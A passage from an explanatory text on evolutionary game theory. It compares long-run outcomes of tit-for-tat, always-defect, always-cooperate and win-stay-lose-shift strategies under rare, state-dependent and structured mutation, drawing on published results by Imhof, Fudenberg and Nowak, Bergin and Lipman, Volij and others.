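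Returning from ALLD to TFT still takes six simultaneous TFT mutants. As ε shrinks, the population's wait at ALLD therefore grows without limit while its wait at TFT stays the same, so ALLD becomes the stochastically stable state. This result doesn't depend on players switching whenever they are indifferent. If they instead keep their strategy in a tie, ALLC players can still accumulate through mutations that arrive one at a time, which are far more likely than six at once.

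Imitation with rare mutation allows the same drift, but the result depends on population size. With 100 players, the chances in the table above make the population cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back, with average stays proportional to 1/0.047, 1/0.01 and 1/0.64. It spends about 82% of its time at TFT, 17% at ALLD and 1% at ALLC. Larger populations do worse:

| Players | Time at TFT | Time at ALLD |
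|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 17% |
| 500 | 74% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 8% | 92% |
| 5,000 | below 0.01% | above 99.99% |

A larger population stays longer at both TFT and ALLD. Its time at TFT grows in proportion to N, because ALLC takes over with probability 1/N. Its time at ALLD eventually grows exponentially with N, because TFT must reach about one-eighteenth of the population by chance before it earns more than the defectors.

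### Why the published results disagree

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found the same cycle among ALLD, TFT and ALLC, and showed that the population can spend practically all its time at TFT, even though ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium of the game. But Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak proved that when mutation is rare, a large population choosing among ALLD, GTFT and ALLC spends nearly all its time at ALLD.

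The two results are compatible, and match length explains much of the difference. A TFT player loses c to a defector once per match, so the loss per round shrinks as matches get longer. In the running example, when matches last ten rounds on average, TFT and ALLD get equal time at a population size of about 1,000, and larger populations favour ALLD. With matches of 100 rounds, the population size for equal time rises to about 220,000.

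In Tkadlec and colleagues' example, however, with b = 1 and c = 0.7, a GTFT player who forgives one defection in ten loses an average of 0.07 per round to a defector, even in an endless match. Leaving ALLD therefore becomes exponentially unlikely as the population grows, while cooperation ends once a neutral mutant takes over, which happens with probability 1/N, and ALLD then easily invades.

The list of strategies matters just as much. With only ALLD and GTFT, Tkadlec and colleagues proved that a large population spends nearly all its time cooperating if GTFT forgives a share of defections below

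$$\frac{b-c}{b+c},$$

and nearly all its time defecting if GTFT forgives more. The limit is 1/2 in the running example and about 18% when c/b = 0.7. A GTFT that forgives one defection in ten is therefore safe against ALLD alone, but adding ALLC moves the population from almost full cooperation to almost none.

The 2005 model also slightly lowers TFT's payoff to account for its complexity, so ALLC spreads by selection instead of drift. García and Traulsen object that two of the three strategies are cooperative, so the choice of strategies favours cooperation even without selection. The objection also applies to the running example, where the population would be at TFT or ALLC two-thirds of the time without selection. The 83% found with 100 players is therefore less impressive than it looks.

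Mistakes change the result again. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, studied endless matches in which players occasionally make the wrong move. They let the mutation rate go to zero first and then let the population grow. TFT wins when ALLD is the only other strategy, but when ALLC is also available, the population ends up at ALLD. With mistakes, ALLC earns more than TFT among TFT players, so ALLC's chance of taking over no longer shrinks as the population grows.

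WSLS does not have this weakness, because it exploits ALLC. Ignoring the small effect of the mistakes themselves, the average payoffs per round are:

| Payoff to the row player | against WSLS | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS | b − c | −c/2 |
| ALLD | b/2 | 0 |

WSLS is risk-dominant against defectors if b − c − c/2 > b/2, or b > 3c. Under weak selection, a large population also spends nearly all its time at WSLS if b > 3c. Under strong selection, b must exceed about 3.6c. Adding TFT lowers the requirement to b > 2c at any strength of selection, because TFT displaces the defectors, which WSLS would struggle to do, and WSLS then only has to resist invasion by defectors. The population spends almost no time at TFT.

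In a population of 10,000 with all four strategies, the population spent 92% of the time at ALLD when b/c = 2 and 96.5% at WSLS when b/c = 2.5. Imhof and colleagues then added a GTFT. At b/c = 1.5, the population spent 63% of the time at GTFT and 36% at ALLD if GTFT forgave one defection in ten, but only 4% at GTFT if it forgave a third of defections. The two-strategy limit on forgiveness given above is 20% at this ratio, which lies between these two rates.

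All of these calculations take the mutation rate to zero before the population becomes large. Simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues with a constant mutation rate of around 1% show high cooperation instead. A claim about the long run is therefore incomplete unless it states the mutation rate, population size and match length.

### Mutation rates that vary by state

The most serious objection to the method is to its assumption that mutation is equally frequent in every state. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) starts from a game with two equilibria, in which two players earn 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 earns 0 and the other earns 4.

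Action 2 is the best reply once more than 40% of the others choose it. About 40% of the population must therefore mutate to leave the all-1 state, compared with about 60% to leave the all-2 state. With equal mutation rates, the population spends nearly all its time at all-2, although everyone would earn more at all-1.

But players at all-1 already earn the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment. Suppose the mutation rate is ε near all-2 but only ε^a near all-1. In a population of N players, the chance of leaving all-1 is then roughly ε^(0.4aN), and the chance of leaving all-2 is roughly ε^(0.6N). If a is above 3/2, all-1 lasts longer and the prediction reverses. When ε is 1%, this condition requires players at all-1 to experiment less than a tenth as often as players at all-2.

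Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that some set of arbitrarily small mutation rates can approximate, as closely as desired, any long-run pattern that is possible without mutation, such as spending 30% of the time at one equilibrium and 70% at the other. Adding rare mutations therefore rules out none of these patterns unless the analyst can justify how often players mutate in each state.

The theorem requires the two mutation rates to go to zero at different speeds. If the rate near all-1 is always a tenth of the rate near all-2, the prediction in the limit is the same as with equal rates. With a = 3/2, the rate near all-2 is ten times the rate near all-1 at ε = 1% and a hundred times at ε = 0.01%. Whether a growing ratio is reasonable depends on what a mutation is, and Bergin and Lipman argue that we can't judge this without a model of mutation.

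In the running example with just TFT and ALLD, the result would reverse only if the two types experimented at very different rates. It takes 6 mutants to leave ALLD and 95 to leave TFT, so a would have to exceed 95/6, or about 16. If TFT players experimented 10% of the time, defectors would have to experiment less than once in 10¹⁵ choices.

Once ALLC opens the path by drift, however, moderate differences in how often players experiment matter. Under imitation with rare mutation and 100 players, ALLD's share of the time rises from 17% to about 67% if defectors experiment a tenth as often as others. If TFT players do so instead, TFT's share rises from 82% to 98%.

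Some replies to Bergin and Lipman derive mutation rates from players' incentives. In *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002), van Damme and Weibull let players reduce their mistakes through effort. Players take more care where a mistake would lose them more, so mistakes are rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this result to players' attention to payoff losses, not to the effort of control.

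This reply helps reciprocity only against direct invasion. A player who switches from TFT to ALLD in a TFT population loses 17 per match, whereas one who switches from ALLD to TFT among defectors loses 1. Careful players would therefore make the first switch less often than the second. But a player who switches from TFT to ALLC loses nothing, so careful players would have no reason to avoid the mutation that starts the drift.

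### Which mutants can arise

Mutation may also lead to some strategies more often than others. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, by García and Traulsen, compares two mutation patterns among eight strategies, each consisting of an opening move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. Under uniform mutation, a player can switch to any of the other seven strategies. Under the alternative, a mutation changes only one of the three parts.

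With uniform mutation, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. When each mutation changed only one part of a strategy, ALLD overtook TFT under much weaker selection, and the population spent less time cooperating. This is probably because TFT populations can still drift easily to ALLC, which differs from TFT in one part, but ALLD can no longer mutate directly to TFT, which differs from it in two.

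They found a similar effect in a public goods game that players may sit out for a small fixed payoff. With uniform mutation and strong selection, the population spent most of its time in a state where players contribute and punish defectors. If players who sat out were reluctant to try joining, the population could instead spend most of its time with nobody playing.

An arbitrary pattern of mutation can produce stranger results. When García and Traulsen swapped two strategies in the network of possible mutations, the most common strategy under strong selection defected once and then always cooperated. The assumption that mutation changes one part of a strategy at a time is at least natural for genes, and perhaps for habits, so its effect deserves more weight than the effects of constructed patterns like this one.

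Uneven mutation has less effect when only two strategies compete. In the running example with 100 players, mutations towards ALLD would have to be about 10³⁴ times as frequent as mutations towards TFT for the population to spend equal time at each. The required ratio grows exponentially with population size.

### Players who prefer simple strategies

Volij's (2001) *In defense of DEFECT* describes a case to which Bergin and Lipman's objection does not apply. Players choose finite automata to play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They care first about their average payoff and, when two automata earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states. In each period, players adopt a best reply to a sample of what others did.

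Players in a TFT population soon switch to ALLC, which is simpler, and then to ALLD. More elaborate reciprocators fail through drift, because players can switch to an equally complex automaton that plays the same moves but ignores what the partner does. ALLD is then the best reply.

If the number of states has an upper limit, universal defection is the only state in which the population can remain when there is no mutation. It is therefore stochastically stable under any pattern of mutation rates.

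TFT was also more costly than ALLC in the 2005 model, yet the population could spend almost all of its time playing TFT. The results differ because Volij's players can work out that ALLC or ALLD would be better and adopt it even if nobody uses it, whereas imitators can adopt it only after a mutant introduces it. Until then, the population cooperates.

The result also depends on how the stability criterion treats complexity. In 1992 Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson used complexity only to break ties in average payoff against the whole population, mutants included. Under their criterion, stable automata cooperate in almost every round. A mutant that is simpler than the residents but does badly against its own kind fails under this criterion, however rare it is, but succeeds under Volij's.

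Volij objects that Binmore and Samuelson's preferences are discontinuous, because a player would choose the complex automaton if one partner in a billion were a mutant and the simple one if none were. The objection is fair as a point about preferences, but real populations probably always contain a few mutants, so the practical question is whether complexity lowers payoffs by more than those mutants do.

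### When less rational players are the residents

Selection may also act on how players choose their strategies, since this strongly affects the outcome. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, tested whether players who reason crudely can resist mutants who maximise expected payoff.

The crude players imagine trying each action once against a partner drawn at random according to their belief, and choose the action that did better. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, as in the ordinary stag hunt. But Das Bairagya and Chakraborty assume that people dislike cheating more than being cheated, so when one player defects on the other, both get less than 0 and the defector gets the least.

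With these payoffs, a crude player who believes that the partner will cooperate with probability x chooses to defect only if both imagined partners defect. The player therefore cooperates with probability

$$1-(1-x)^2,$$

which is greater than x whenever x is between 0 and 1. A belief of 10% leads to cooperation 19% of the time, so as two such players keep revising their beliefs about each other, they converge on mutual cooperation. Expected-payoff maximisers may settle on defection instead. If the cheated player earns −1 and the cheat −2, a maximiser cooperates only when x is above 25%.

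Das Bairagya and Chakraborty averaged the payoffs over all starting beliefs and found that the crude rule was an ESS for every payoff combination of this kind. It resisted both maximisers and players who imagine two trials of each action. Maximisers were not an ESS over most of the range.

This result depends on the altered payoffs. In an ordinary stag hunt, defecting on a cooperator gives a payoff between 0 and 1, and an imagined trial of cooperation wins only if the partner cooperates. The crude player then cooperates with probability x, and beliefs no longer move towards cooperation. The test also introduces one rare mutant type into an infinite population, so it does not show how long crude cooperators would last in a finite population, where two ways of reasoning that lead to the same behaviour could replace each other by drift.
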